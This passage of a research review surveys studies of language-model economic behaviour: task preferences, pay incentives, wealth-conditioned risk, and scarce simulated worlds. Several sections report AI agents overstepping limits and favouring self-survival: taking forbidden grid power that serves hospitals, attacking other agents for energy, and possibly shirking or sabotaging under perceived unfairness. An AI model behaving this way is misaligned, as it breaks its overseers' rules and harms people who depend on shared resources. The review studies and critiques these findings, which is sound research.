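The researchers say that prices differed between languages by up to about a hundredfold, but Llama's price in Chinese was more than a thousand times its price in English. Before this comparison, Llama had looked like the most stable model, since it gave the same answer whether the appointment was with a doctor, a lawyer or a hairdresser. Living costs don't explain the pattern, because they are not higher where people speak these languages.

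Other changes had smaller effects. Writing the request in the first person cut GPT-4o's price by about half and more than doubled DeepSeek's. Some refusals are hard to explain as a trade-off. Several models turned down money for waiting zero minutes and, when asked why, often replied that the offer was suspicious. DeepSeek tended to refuse round sums such as €10 or €100. Asking the models to reason first removed many of these oddities but made their answers noisier.

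All six models are now old, but the newer models in the later study of users in different countries also gave different prices from one another. The prices in both studies were for the user's time, so they don't measure a model's own reservation wage.

### Which tasks models pick for themselves

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between two tasks and then do the one they picked. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one experiment, both options were the same kind of work, but one was twice as long, for example converting 40 temperatures instead of 20. Three kinds of work were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (crossword clues, metaphors and joke meanings for acronyms).

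Most models chose the smaller batch more often for tedious work than for creative work. A preference for writing less would not explain this difference if the outputs were the same length. The difference was larger in more capable models, with a correlation of 0.83 among the nine that always reason before answering. Among the nine that did not reason, the correlation was 0.58 and not statistically significant. The reasoning models also tended to choose larger batches of creative work, so they were not just avoiding effort.

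One interpretation is that tedious work has negative value for these models and creative work has positive value. Another is that the models avoid tasks they might get wrong. A model can easily make a mistake when sorting 160 words, but there is no correct answer to check 160 metaphors against. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by using dull tasks that a model never gets wrong.

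The same study reports that models seek "leisure". The researchers told the models that they had free time and could write about anything, and 84% of the resulting essays were contemplative, often about memory or attention. Another model invented 20 questions to prompt similar writing, and the researchers offered these alongside 180 real questions from Quora. Nearly every model preferred the invented questions.

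This is nearly circular, since a model inclined to write about memory will probably also pick a question about memory. It also isn't leisure in the economist's sense, because the model writes something in both cases. When given tools as well as free time, Claude Opus 4.6 drew mathematical patterns and GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. More capable models did more with their free time.

Models also strongly avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. By the study's estimate, they would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven. Among professional tasks, they preferred scientific and technical work to real estate, although they agreed with one another less than they did about the Quora questions. Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences emergent, because companies presumably want assistants that will do dull jobs. However, the researchers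 had no base models for comparison, so they can't say which stage of training is responsible.

Anthropic tests for similar preferences as part of its welfare assessments, which consider whether a model's interests might matter morally. For Claude Mythos Preview, released in 2026, it compared 3,600 artificial tasks in pairs. According to *Task Preferences*, an online summary of the results, Anthropic's models mainly preferred tasks that were helpful, harmless and difficult. Mythos Preview favoured difficult tasks more than any earlier model, and was the first to show a clear preference for tasks that gave it more autonomy. If these results and the tedium experiment are both right, models seek out difficult work but avoid dull work.

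*Social Priors* (2026) extends the choice between creative and tedious tasks by letting models turn down both, as people usually can. It also varies who benefits from the work. However, a model that stops working may be reacting to the exit option itself, or using it just because it is available. In *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025), the small model Qwen2.5-7B sometimes left a conversation and then explained that the prompt offering the exit "could be a bit taxing". As a control, the researchers gave it a tool that only produced a random word, and it used that tool to avoid answering questions.

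### Whether pay buys effort

If models dislike some work, higher pay might make up for it. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) offered five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, a choice between two tasks. The models were more likely to pick a task when promised $1,000 for success. A threat of punishment also made them more likely to pick it, although a worker free to choose would normally avoid a job that carried a penalty. The models may have taken the promise or threat as a sign that the task was important. Once they had started work, telling them that the task was meaningless made their answers shorter and worse, but promising a reward did not reliably improve them.

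*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) also found that offering models pay did not improve their performance. It tested 23 models, up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on eight tasks that economists use to measure effort, such as adding numbers and counting zeros in a table. But pay could have made little difference in this test. The models got every addition right without it. They averaged 25% on Sudoku, but a limit of 2,048 output tokens, including reasoning, prevented them from working much longer on a puzzle.

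*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) avoided both problems by using writing tasks, which can always be done better, and by offering rewards that matched each model's stated preferences. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, first ranked outcomes in much the same way as in *Utility Engineering*. They then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if they won. A panel of other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

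The judges preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome only 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the researchers instead stressed how important it was to do well, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time. The models could therefore write better than they normally did, but the chance of a favourite outcome did not make them do so. They may not have believed in the sponsor, but their work got worse when its cause was harmful, so they had taken its purpose into account. This is strong evidence that a model's ranking of outcomes need not motivate its work. It also suggests that models are unlikely to work harder for more pay, at least when the pay is only a sentence in a prompt.

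### Rejected work and faith in the system

Bad working conditions may still change what models say. Hall, Imas and Nguyen (2026), in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model was "Worker C" in a team of four, and had to summarise a technical document according to strict rules. The researchers varied four conditions independently:

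- **The work.** The manager either accepted the summary quickly with clear feedback, or rejected adequate work through five or six rounds without explaining what was wrong.
- **The pay.** After the task, the model learned that all four workers had received equal credits, or that the split was unequal because of performance, a coin toss or favouritism towards a human-operated system.
- **The manager.** The manager was either respectful or curt.
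- **The stakes.** Half the models read that low performers might be shut down and replaced.

Afterwards, each model rated political statements from 1 to 7 and wrote tweets and opinion pieces. Having their work repeatedly rejected lowered the models' stated faith in the system, and the largest change was in their agreement that society needs radical restructuring. Of the three models, only Sonnet also became more supportive of redistribution, unions and the idea that AI companies owe their models fair treatment. Pay and the manager's manner made little difference.

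The average shift was only 2% to 5% of the scale. Sonnet had the largest effect, with a Cohen's d of −0.6, meaning that its average answers with and without the rejections differed by 0.6 standard deviations. Researchers usually call that a medium to large effect, but 5% of a scale from 1 to 7 is only about 0.3 points. A d of −0.6 therefore implies that Sonnet's answers normally varied by only about half a point. The same shift would count as small among people, whose political views differ far more.

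The design also combines several kinds of bad treatment. A model whose work kept being rejected did more work, had a longer conversation and dealt with an unreasonable manager. A comparison group given useful feedback over five rounds of revision would show whether the repetition or the unfairness mattered. Hall and colleagues accept that the models may be playing the role of a disgruntled worker, and some of the models' text mentions that they might be in a study.

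In a smaller follow-up, the models wrote a note for a future instance of themselves that would work in a different setting. The notes were rarely political, but they nearly always described the working conditions. In one, Gemini advised its successor to "remember the feeling of having no voice". New instances then read the notes and did the easy version of the job. On average, those whose predecessors' work had been rejected still expressed less faith in the system. This may be the study's most practical result, since many companies let their agents keep notes between sessions, but the researchers call it preliminary.

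The study shows that working conditions can change the attitudes a model expresses, but it doesn't measure labour supply. The models could not refuse another revision, do less work or ask for more credits. They learned about their pay only after finishing, so the small effect of pay on their attitudes doesn't show whether it would work as an incentive. Hall and colleagues suspect that agents that think the system is unfair may shirk or sabotage their work, and plan to test this. Nobody has yet shown whether a model would ask for more pay before attempting a sixth draft if its first five had been rejected without explanation.

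## Telling a model that it is rich or poor

The simplest way to simulate wealth or scarcity is to change how much money the prompt says a character has. If nothing else changes, any difference in the model's choices must come from the money. But researchers have usually also changed something else, such as the character's goal, job or education. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026) reports the largest effect so far, and it has this problem too.

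### A slot machine and three bank balances

Dubedy had GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, play three slot machines as a rich, middle-income or poor person. In each round, the model either bet an amount of its choice or stopped. A win returned twice the stake, and a loss returned nothing. One machine paid out 50% of the time and another 35%. The third started at 40%, and its chance of paying out rose by five percentage points with each consecutive loss, up to 80%. The model was not told the odds. It played 50 sessions of up to 50 rounds for each combination of role and machine.

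| Role | Starting balance | Goal in the prompt | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | $10,000 | "Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk." | 1.11 |
| Middle | $500 | "Achieve steady growth while managing risk." | 7.83 |
| Poor | $50 | "Take calculated risks to improve your financial situation." | 37.39 |

These averages understate the difference, because a round in which the model stops still counts as a round. The published figures imply that the model in the rich role placed a single bet of about $100 in 16 of 150 sessions and refused to play in the other 134. In the poor role, it chose to stop in only five sessions. The others ended at the 50-round limit or, presumably, when the money ran out.

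Dubedy explains this with prospect theory, arguing that someone with $50 is in the domain of losses. But being poor is not the same as having just lost money, and there is no mention of a loss in the listed balances and goals.

The difference in goals is a bigger problem. GPT-4.1 refused to gamble when its instructions said to avoid unnecessary risk, and gambled when they said to take calculated risks. A model that followed these instructions would do the same, even if its stated wealth had no effect on it. Dubedy lists the 200-fold difference in balances as a limitation, but not the difference in goals.

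In partial defence, he points out that the poor role's prompt said nothing about playing 34 times as long as the rich role. But a model that follows "take calculated risks" afresh in each round will keep playing until something stops it. The rest of the data fits this reading, because the model doesn't seem to have learned much from its losses. The poor role's rating of the risk hardly changed between the first round and the last, and across all roles the model judged the 35% machine "likely biased" in only 2% of rounds.

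### What a risk-averse player would do

On the machine that pays 35% of the time, a dollar bet returns 0.35 × $2 = $0.70 on average, so the player loses 30 cents. Suppose a player has wealth W, bets b and gets utility u from money. If the player is risk averse, then

0.35 × u(W + b) + 0.65 × u(W − b) ≤ u(W − 0.3b) < u(W)

The left side is the value of playing. The first inequality holds because a risk-averse player never prefers a gamble to receiving its average outcome for certain. The second holds because that average is less than the player already has. Both hold for any W, so a risk-averse player who knows the odds refuses the bet whether they have $50 or $10,000. The 50% machine is no better, since it adds risk without raising the average.

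If the third machine's odds reset after each win, someone who always bets the same amount wins about 45% of rounds and loses about 10 cents per dollar bet, even though the machine looks more favorable. A player could profit only by betting heavily after several losses, but the model in the poor role kept its bets small and steady.

An income effect therefore can't explain why the model gambled in the poor role. The coin toss discussed earlier, which paid $60 or cost $50, was different because it made money on average, so whether it was worth the risk could depend on the player's wealth.

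The poor role might still have had a reason to play. It didn't know the odds, and a few small bets would have revealed something about them. But this is a better reason for the rich role, which could lose $5 without noticing. A poor person might also need a particular sum urgently. Someone with $50 who must have $100 by tonight has a 35% chance if he bets everything at once. In $5 bets, his chance of reaching $100 before going broke is

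1 / (1 + (0.65/0.35)^10) ≈ 0.002

or about one in 500. The poor role's median bet was $5, so it did not gamble like a desperate person with a target either.

### Separating wealth from goals

To find out whether the balance or the goal mattered, a researcher would have to test every balance with every goal. The table shows this crossed design, with Dubedy's results in the only cells he tested.

| Goal in the prompt | $50 | $500 | $10,000 |
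|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – |
| Preserve wealth | – | – | 1.1 rounds |
| Steady growth | – | 7.8 rounds | – |
| Take calculated risks | 37.4 rounds | – | – |

Comparing cells along a row would show the effect of wealth, and comparing them down a column would show the effect of the goal. If a player with $50 also stopped immediately when instructed to preserve wealth, the goal would be a better explanation than wealth. The two could also interact, since a model might interpret a calculated risk differently for a rich person. The top row matters most here because the model isn't given a goal.

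The words "rich" and "poor" should also vary independently of the balance, because a model may respond to the label and not the number. At 50 sessions per cell on each machine, the twelve cells would take 1,800 sessions, which is four times as many as Dubedy ran but still inexpensive.

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) supply some of the missing evidence in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, because they changed the goal without describing anyone as rich or poor. In one task, six older models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, could leave safely or choose among three gambles that all lost money on average. When the prompt asked the model to set its own target, the share of games ending in bankruptcy rose from about 19% to about 36%. Telling the model to maximise its reward made no difference. Setting a target raised the bankruptcy rate for every model, by between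 0.3 and 33 percentage points.

So a sentence about goals can double the rate of ruin. But "set your own target" and "take calculated risks" are different instructions, so we can't tell from this result how much of Dubedy's gap comes from the goals.

Lee and colleagues also have better evidence on prospect theory than Dubedy does, because their players actually lost money during the game. In a separate slot-machine task, every game started with $100. After one loss, models that could choose their bets raised the ratio of bet to remaining balance by 58%. With a fixed bet, that ratio rose by 10%, only because the balance had shrunk. Prospect theory predicts roughly this kind of loss chasing. But the models also raised their bets by 28% after a win, and the measure inflates both the 58% and 28% figures by counting every reduction as zero.

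### Changing the money without describing a person

Poker allows a cleaner test, because a researcher can take chips from one player and leave everything else unchanged. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this with six recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. Most of the models became more cautious when they had fewer chips, whereas Dubedy's poor role had the opposite effect. The researchers gave the models no instruction about risk along with the smaller stack.

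In another experiment, every player still had 1,000 chips, but the big blind, a compulsory opening bet, rose in steps from 10 chips to 200. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cut back most, with the share of hands it voluntarily entered falling by about five percentage points at each step. GPT-5.4 mainly cut back on raising. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which already stayed out of most hands, hardly changed.

I would not rely too heavily on poker as a stand-in for poverty, because chips have no value outside the game and having few of them changes which hands are worth playing. A model that folds more often when it is short of chips may just be adjusting its poker strategy. Offering it an unrelated lottery during the game would show whether its caution extends beyond poker.

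Another approach is to change the sum that a model has to invest. In the 2024 version of their study, Ouyang and colleagues raised this sum from $10 to as much as $500 without assigning the models any character. The models invested a fairly stable share of it. A person with logarithmic utility and no other money would also invest the same share of $10 as of $500, so this result does not show that wealth has no effect.

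The problem is that the whole endowment was available to invest, whereas wealth in the ordinary sense includes money that isn't at stake, such as savings in another account. A person with logarithmic utility and $10,000 in savings should judge a $10 investment almost entirely by its average return, while someone with no savings should be more careful. Researchers can test this by holding the $10 fixed and changing only the savings.

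### Adding an income to a described person

Studies that simulate survey respondents usually include income as one trait among several. In *Is Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk-Averse?*, Lim had GPT-4o-mini answer ten times as each of 15,000 real respondents from the United States, Australia and Germany. The prompt gave each person's income along with details such as age, gender, education and work. The model then stated how much financial risk it would take, and Lim put the answers on a scale where 4 meant no risk.

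GPT-4o-mini portrayed people with lower incomes as more cautious, and it appeared to exaggerate the link between income and caution. After adjusting for the other traits, Lim found no significant effect of income among the real respondents. Based on the published coefficient, going from no income to $35,000 a year lowered risk aversion in the model's answers by about 0.47 points, and going from $35,000 to $350,000 lowered it by only another 0.10. At least a quarter of the sample had no income, so much of this effect may come from having no income rather than a lower one.

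The evidence that the model exaggerates the link between income and risk aversion is weaker than the regression suggests. The unadjusted correlation was almost identical in the model's answers (−0.078) and in people's (−0.080). Lim also notes that lower income predicted more caution among people when the analysis left out education. The exaggeration is much clearer for employment, where the correlation was −0.61 for the model and −0.18 for people. But the model's adjusted gap between men and women was smaller than the real one.

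Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, used the same kind of role prompt for lottery choices, giving GPT-4o and o1-mini the age, gender, education and monthly income of real people in four cities. In every city, GPT-4o was more risk averse than the real people, whereas Lim's simulated respondents were less risk averse than the real ones on average. In Dhaka, where the sample was taxi drivers, the estimates imply that the drivers valued an even chance of winning 20 or 1 at about 8.7, while GPT-4o in their role valued it at about 5.4. GPT-4o overestimated risk aversion by even more in Sydney, which a stereotype of poor people as cautious would not explain. Song and colleagues report no separate effect of income.

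An older study found that giving a model a profile can change how much risk it takes, even if the profile doesn't mention income or wealth. In *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2024) gave three models profiles that included sex, age and education. With a profile, GPT-4 Turbo took considerably more risk than without one, while Gemini 1.0 Pro took less. If a researcher had compared a poor character with no character, either change could have looked like an effect of poverty. The right comparison is with a character whose finances are ordinary.

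### Stereotypes of the rich and the poor

Less money led to more gambling in Dubedy's experiment, but to more caution in Lim's and in the poker games. Most of the theories in the earlier table predict caution, so observing it does little to distinguish between them.

Jia and colleagues list several human studies with conflicting results, so these studies don't establish which answer is more realistic. Binswanger found no significant differences by wealth in India. E. M. Liu found that wealthier Chinese cotton farmers were less risk averse, while Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen linked higher incomes in Vietnam to lower loss aversion.

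A model may instead be reproducing cultural stereotypes of rich and poor people. Dubedy concedes that his results could be "stereotype completion", but suggests that the distinction may not matter if the stereotype and the economic theory predict the same behaviour. I think it does matter, because their predictions differ when the wording and the balance are varied separately. A model completing a stereotype should respond to the word "poor" even when its balance is large, whereas an income effect should appear when the balance changes, even if the prompt never mentions poverty.

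There is good evidence that models stereotype in general. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared simulated answers from four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, with real surveys. The simulated gaps between groups were two to four times too large. For example, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in a model's answers. Larger models were no better. The prompts didn't include income, so the study didn't test whether models also exaggerate the differences between rich and poor people, though it is plausible that they do.

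How strongly a model shows a stereotype also depends on the question. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) gave two small models profiles of 400 fictional people, half of them women.

| What the model had to do | Llama 3 8B: men | Llama 3 8B: women | OLMo 2 7B: men | OLMo 2 7B: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label the person's attitude (share called risk averse) | 24.5% | 94.5% | 16% | 90% |
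| Invest up to $10 as the person (average put into shares) | $6.33 | $5.11 | $7.13 | $6.50 |
| Choose between lotteries as the person (loss aversion, lambda) | 0.52 | 0.49 | 1.03 | 1.04 |

The gap is very large in the labels, modest in the investments and absent in the lotteries. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited ability to connect a character with a complicated choice. The lottery prompt also stated the gamble's average payoff, so the models may have relied on arithmetic instead of the character. The study compared characters by gender and age and gave each the same $10, so the table doesn't directly measure the effect of wealth. But the mismatch between labels and choices is a reason for caution about Lim's study, which asked for a self-description, and about Dubedy's finding that a model in the poor role labelled its own strategy "risk seeking" in about 85% of rounds.

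Stereotypes can also seem to explain either result, because novels and news stories contain both reckless poor gamblers and poor families who count every penny. To test this explanation, a researcher could ask the same model what share of people with $50 would play the machine, before or separately from asking it to play as one of them. If its forecasts changed with the prompt in the same way as its choices, that would support the stereotype explanation. If it forecast caution but gambled in the role, the instructions would be a more likely cause.

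### Patience and sharing

Almost all of this work is about risk. The patience experiments described earlier mostly varied dates, amounts or the type of person. The strongest role prompt among them, from Rios-Sialer and colleagues, described heroin use. A direct test would give a character with $50 or $10,000 in savings a choice between $100 now and $120 in a month, without mentioning thrift or recklessness. This test would matter more than another gambling study because the theories disagree most about patience.

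Studies of sharing have varied the size of the pot, which is different from the wealth of the person dividing it. Suppose a dictator with $10,000 in savings divides $100 with someone who has $50. If the Fehr–Schmidt formula applies to total wealth, a dictator with a greed aversion above 0.5 should give away all $100, since the dictator would still be far richer. If their savings were reversed, the same dictator should keep everything. A model that splits the money evenly in both cases is probably following a rule for dividing pots that ignores both people's wealth.

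## Scarce and abundant simulated worlds

In a simulated world, a model's choices in one turn affect what it has in the next, so it can run out of something, whereas a prompt that gives a character $50 only describes scarcity. Several research groups have built such worlds and varied the supply of power, fish or paid work. When agents behave differently in a poorer world, their preferences may have changed, or they may have the same preferences but fewer options. A third explanation that turns out to matter is that the agents misjudged how much they needed.

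### Taking forbidden power

In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) placed four copies of one model in a set of connected rooms for 13 turns. Each agent lost one unit of power per turn and shut down permanently at zero. It could draw up to 5 units at a time from a shared battery, or take 10 units from the city grid. The prompt forbade using the grid because it powered hospitals and homes. Agents could also talk and give each other power.

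By the researchers' calculation, an agent needs 12.5 units to last 13 turns. In the low-resource condition, each agent starts with 10 units and the battery holds another 10. The group's shortfall is therefore

4 × (12.5 − 10) = 10

which is exactly what the battery contains, so equal shares would save everyone. In the medium and high conditions, each agent starts with 15 or 30 units, so nobody needs any extra power.

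The study tested 11 models, all now old, ten times in each condition. These tests make up 330 of its 570 runs, and the other 240 tested ways to make two of the models behave better. The table shows how many times the four agents used the grid in an average run, and what share of the agents survived when resources were low.

| Model | Grid use, high | Grid use, medium | Grid use, low | Survived, low |
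|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 | 100% |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 30.8 | 34.2 | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B distilled version) | 18.0 | 23.2 | 21.0 | 98% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.2 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 93% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 68% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.9 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 50% |
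| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 45% |

Mohammadi and Yavari describe three types of behaviour, which can overlap. "Ethical" models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, hardly ever used the grid. "Exploitative" models, such as o4-mini, used it heavily in every condition. "Context-dependent" models, such as Qwen 2.5 72B, used it more when resources were low. They report that five of the 11 models changed their use of the grid significantly between conditions. For one of the five, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, the average rose only from 0.0 to 0.9 and varied a lot between runs, so four is probably a safer count.

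Need can't explain most of this grid use. Taking power from the grid once gives an agent four times what it lacks in the low condition, so four uses would cover the whole group. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 36 uses, which brought in 360 units for a group that was 10 units short. For the three models that used the grid most, most of the increase also came between the high and medium conditions, and in both of those every agent already had enough to finish.

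The published reasoning suggests that some agents got the arithmetic wrong. In one run, a Gemini 2.0 Flash agent with 13 units and 11 turns to go decided it needed more power. Three turns later, it called 16 units "dangerously low". The simulation may have encouraged such mistakes, because it shows a crisis warning whenever an agent's power drops below 5 units. An agent that simply waits will see that warning near the end if it starts with 15 units, even though it has enough to survive, but not if it starts with 30.

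In the low condition, fewer than half of the agents running the two most ethical models survived. The published totals imply that these groups emptied the battery, and none of their agents gave any units back. Presumably some agents drew 5 units, twice what they needed, and left the others with nothing.

### Whether plenty makes agents share

Hanson's theory and an ordinary income effect both predict that agents will share more when resources are abundant. In the high condition, agents started with more than twice the power they needed, but seven of the 11 models never gave any away. The most frequent giver, GPT-4o-mini, made 0.8 gifts per run, compared with 1.6 when resources were low. Taken at face value, these results count against that prediction.

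But the test is weaker than it looks. An agent with 30 units has no use for a gift from another agent with 30 units, so even a very generous agent would have had little reason to give, whereas in a dictator game the other player can always use the money. Giving also took time, since both agents had to walk to a particular table first. A proper test of the prediction would need a rich agent with a poor neighbour.

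The agents could share power when the prompt gave them a reason. In another version, Mohammadi and Yavari added two short directives to the prompt. One said that the agent feels guilty after using the grid, and the other said that giving or receiving power at the table brings satisfaction and a sense of connection. The results table shows the total power that agents gave each other in an average run.

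| Model | Prompt | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Original | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | With guilt and connection | 46.1 | 19.6 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Original | 6.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | With guilt and connection | 23.6 | 18.6 | 18.9 |

With the new directives, Qwen gave almost nine times as much in the high condition as in the low one, which fits the generosity prediction. Gemini gave only slightly more, and much less relative to its starting power. Even Qwen's result isn't clearly an effect of wealth. In the low condition its agents took about 208 units from the grid, so they didn't stay poor for long, and they may have spent their turns at the grid instead of at the table. Because the prompt made receiving as pleasant as giving, some agents may also have passed the same power back and forth.

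In *The Energy Society* (July 2026), Hansen, Tonini and colleagues also found no sharing when energy was abundant. They put five small models, including Gemma4-E4B and Qwen3.5-9B, in one economy for 30 rounds. Every token an agent wrote used energy, and larger models used more per token. Agents earned energy by answering exam questions, and one that ran out stopped working until another agent donated some. The researchers prompted the agents to survive and to maximise either their own energy or the group's total.

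Agents maximising their own energy never donated. Under the group goal, Gemma4-E4B donated on 29% of its turns, and nearly all of the group's donations went to the two largest models, which kept running out of energy. In a version where larger models did not use extra energy, energy was plentiful, no agent ran out, and none donated under either goal.

That was the correct choice in both cases, because a gift to a working agent takes energy from the giver and leaves the group's total unchanged. The earlier donations are harder to justify. The two largest models earned only 0.45 and 0.36 units for each unit they spent, so keeping them going reduced the total the agents were supposed to maximise. Either the donors misjudged this, or they had a tendency to rescue others that their instructions don't explain. Under either explanation, they were responding to another agent's need and not to their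 own wealth.

The best evidence for generosity in abundance comes from *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025). Its simulated world is based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which agents move around a grid collecting food. Where energy was plentiful, GPT-4o agents shared often, but GPT-4.1-mini agents rarely did. In a separate test with no food, GPT-4o never shared. The two worlds also differed in other ways, including the number of agents. An income effect could by itself explain GPT-4o's behaviour, since an agent close to starvation has little to give, however generous it is.

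### Draining a shared reserve

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, July 2026) has the cleanest comparison of scarcity and abundance. Four copies of one model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3) share an energy reserve for 24 rounds. Each agent produces some surplus energy by day and needs more at night. After using its own battery, each is normally 2.75 kWh short, so the group is 11 kWh short. An agent can request energy from the reserve, switch off some of its appliances, or buy expensive energy from outside.

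The reserve refills each day by

r × S × (1 − S/K)

where S is the amount stored, K is the reserve's capacity (60 kWh at first) and r is the rate of renewal. It refills fastest when half full, by rK/4. The researchers changed only r, which moved this peak from 13.75 kWh, more than the group lacks, to 9.17 kWh, which is less. The prompt, the opening reserve and the agents' needs stayed the same.

They measured how far the reserve fell below half full, averaged over the run. A gap of 0 means that it never did, and a gap of 1 would mean that it was always empty. (Heavy use reduces capacity slightly, and the measure allows for that.)

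| Agents | Peak refill 13.75 | Peak refill 11 | Peak refill 10 | Peak refill 9.17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Fixed rule (calculated) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.58 |

The models kept the reserve healthy in abundance and drained it in scarcity, but the last row gives a reason to doubt that their character changed. It applies the paper's formulas to imaginary agents that, in every world, keep all their daytime surplus and then request whatever they still lack at night. These agents never cut back to protect the reserve. In the harshest world they would empty it in round 14, and Grok emptied it in round 14.3 on average. Grok seems to have behaved the same way in all four worlds, with good results in two and bad results in the other two.

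GPT-5.4-mini held back a little, so its reserve lasted until about round 20. Gemini requested more energy than it needed to cover its shortfall, probably because it had put some of its surplus into the reserve during the day.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared the models with self-interested optimisers, calculating what these would do if they valued each round at 0.95 or 0.90 times the one before. At 0.95, the optimisers preserve the reserve in every condition. At 0.90, they preserve it in abundance and drain it in scarcity, much as the models did. So the same degree of impatience in scarcity and abundance would also produce the pattern.

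The researchers don't claim to have measured a discount rate, and they couldn't have, because the fixed rule produces the same "impatient" result without weighing the future at all. Giving the models more time to reason reduced Gemini's gap in the harshest world from 0.46 to 0.10, while the other two models hardly changed. Gemini's gap was therefore probably due to poor planning, not a preference for getting energy sooner.

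### Norms in harsh and rich lakes

Agents can also respond to scarcity by changing their group's rules. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, tested this with groups of agents that fish in a shared lake. The agents decide how hard to fish, punish one another, and vote on a common rule. Fish breed three times as fast in the rich version of the lake as in the harsh one. Each agent starts with an assigned norm, either altruistic, such as preserving the lake for future generations, or selfish, such as catching as much as possible. A run ends when the fish run out, an agent starves, or 50 rounds have passed.

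In the harsh lake, groups of Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-4o lasted longer if they started out altruistic. Groups of smaller models collapsed early whichever way they started. In the rich lake, smaller models often lasted longer if they started out selfish, because altruistic agents sometimes caught too little and starved even though the lake was full of fish.

This resembles Morris's argument that circumstances decide which values work. His theory also requires people to adopt those values, and the models differed in this respect. In the rich lake, DeepSeek-R1 quickly adjusted the fishing effort that its norms called for and cautiously raised it after round 40, while GPT-4o barely changed the effort its norms called for. The choice of model explained 28% of the variation in how long groups lasted in the rich lake, and the mix of altruistic and selfish starting norms explained 2%.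 However, survival time doesn't measure generosity, so the study can't show whether the rich lake made any model more generous.

### Work and exploration

In the Sugarscape-style world, moving uses 2 units of energy and staying still uses 1. Once energy was plentiful and the population had reached its limit of 60, GPT-4.1-mini agents settled down among the food, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. Agents with unchanged preferences would also settle down, because the main use for a large store of energy was reproduction, which was no longer possible. GPT-4o agents had no such practical reason to keep exploring. Hanson's theory could explain either behavior, since his foragers work fewer hours and also love to explore.

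Hansen and colleagues cut the number of jobs per round from 12 to six, which was fairly mild scarcity for five agents. The effects were mixed. Among agents maximising their own energy, the three smallest models stayed active for all 30 rounds with either number of jobs. Qwen3-8B's average fell from 14.0 active rounds to 9.2, while Qwen3.5-9B's rose from 5.2 to 7.2.

Some agents with the group goal even did better. Qwen3.5-4B went from earning 0.86 units of energy per unit spent to earning 1.28, partly because it picked more hard jobs and solved more of them. It also spent only 42 units a round on deciding what to do, down from 74. A shorter list of jobs takes fewer tokens to think about, and tokens use energy in this economy. With only five runs per condition, some of these differences may be noise, but none of them needs a change in preferences to explain it.

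### When the prompt sets a survival goal

Three of these simulations told agents to preserve themselves. Mohammadi and Yavari's prompt, which they call neutral, says that the agent's "primary goal is to survive". The energy-reserve prompt tells each agent to maintain its own electricity service throughout the run, and the prompt for the exam-question economy gives survival as the main motivation. An agent that takes power from a hospital under such a prompt is following one instruction at the expense of another. This is worrying for anyone planning to use the agent, but it is poor evidence that the model values its own survival by default.

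Masumori and Ikegami gave their agents no explicit survival goal. Their prompt lists the rules, including that agents die when they run out of energy and can kill other agents to take their energy. In the test without food, two agents start next to each other with 20 units of energy each. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83% of trials. Some models therefore fight over resources without an explicit survival goal, although a rule that explains how to kill for energy is quite a strong hint.

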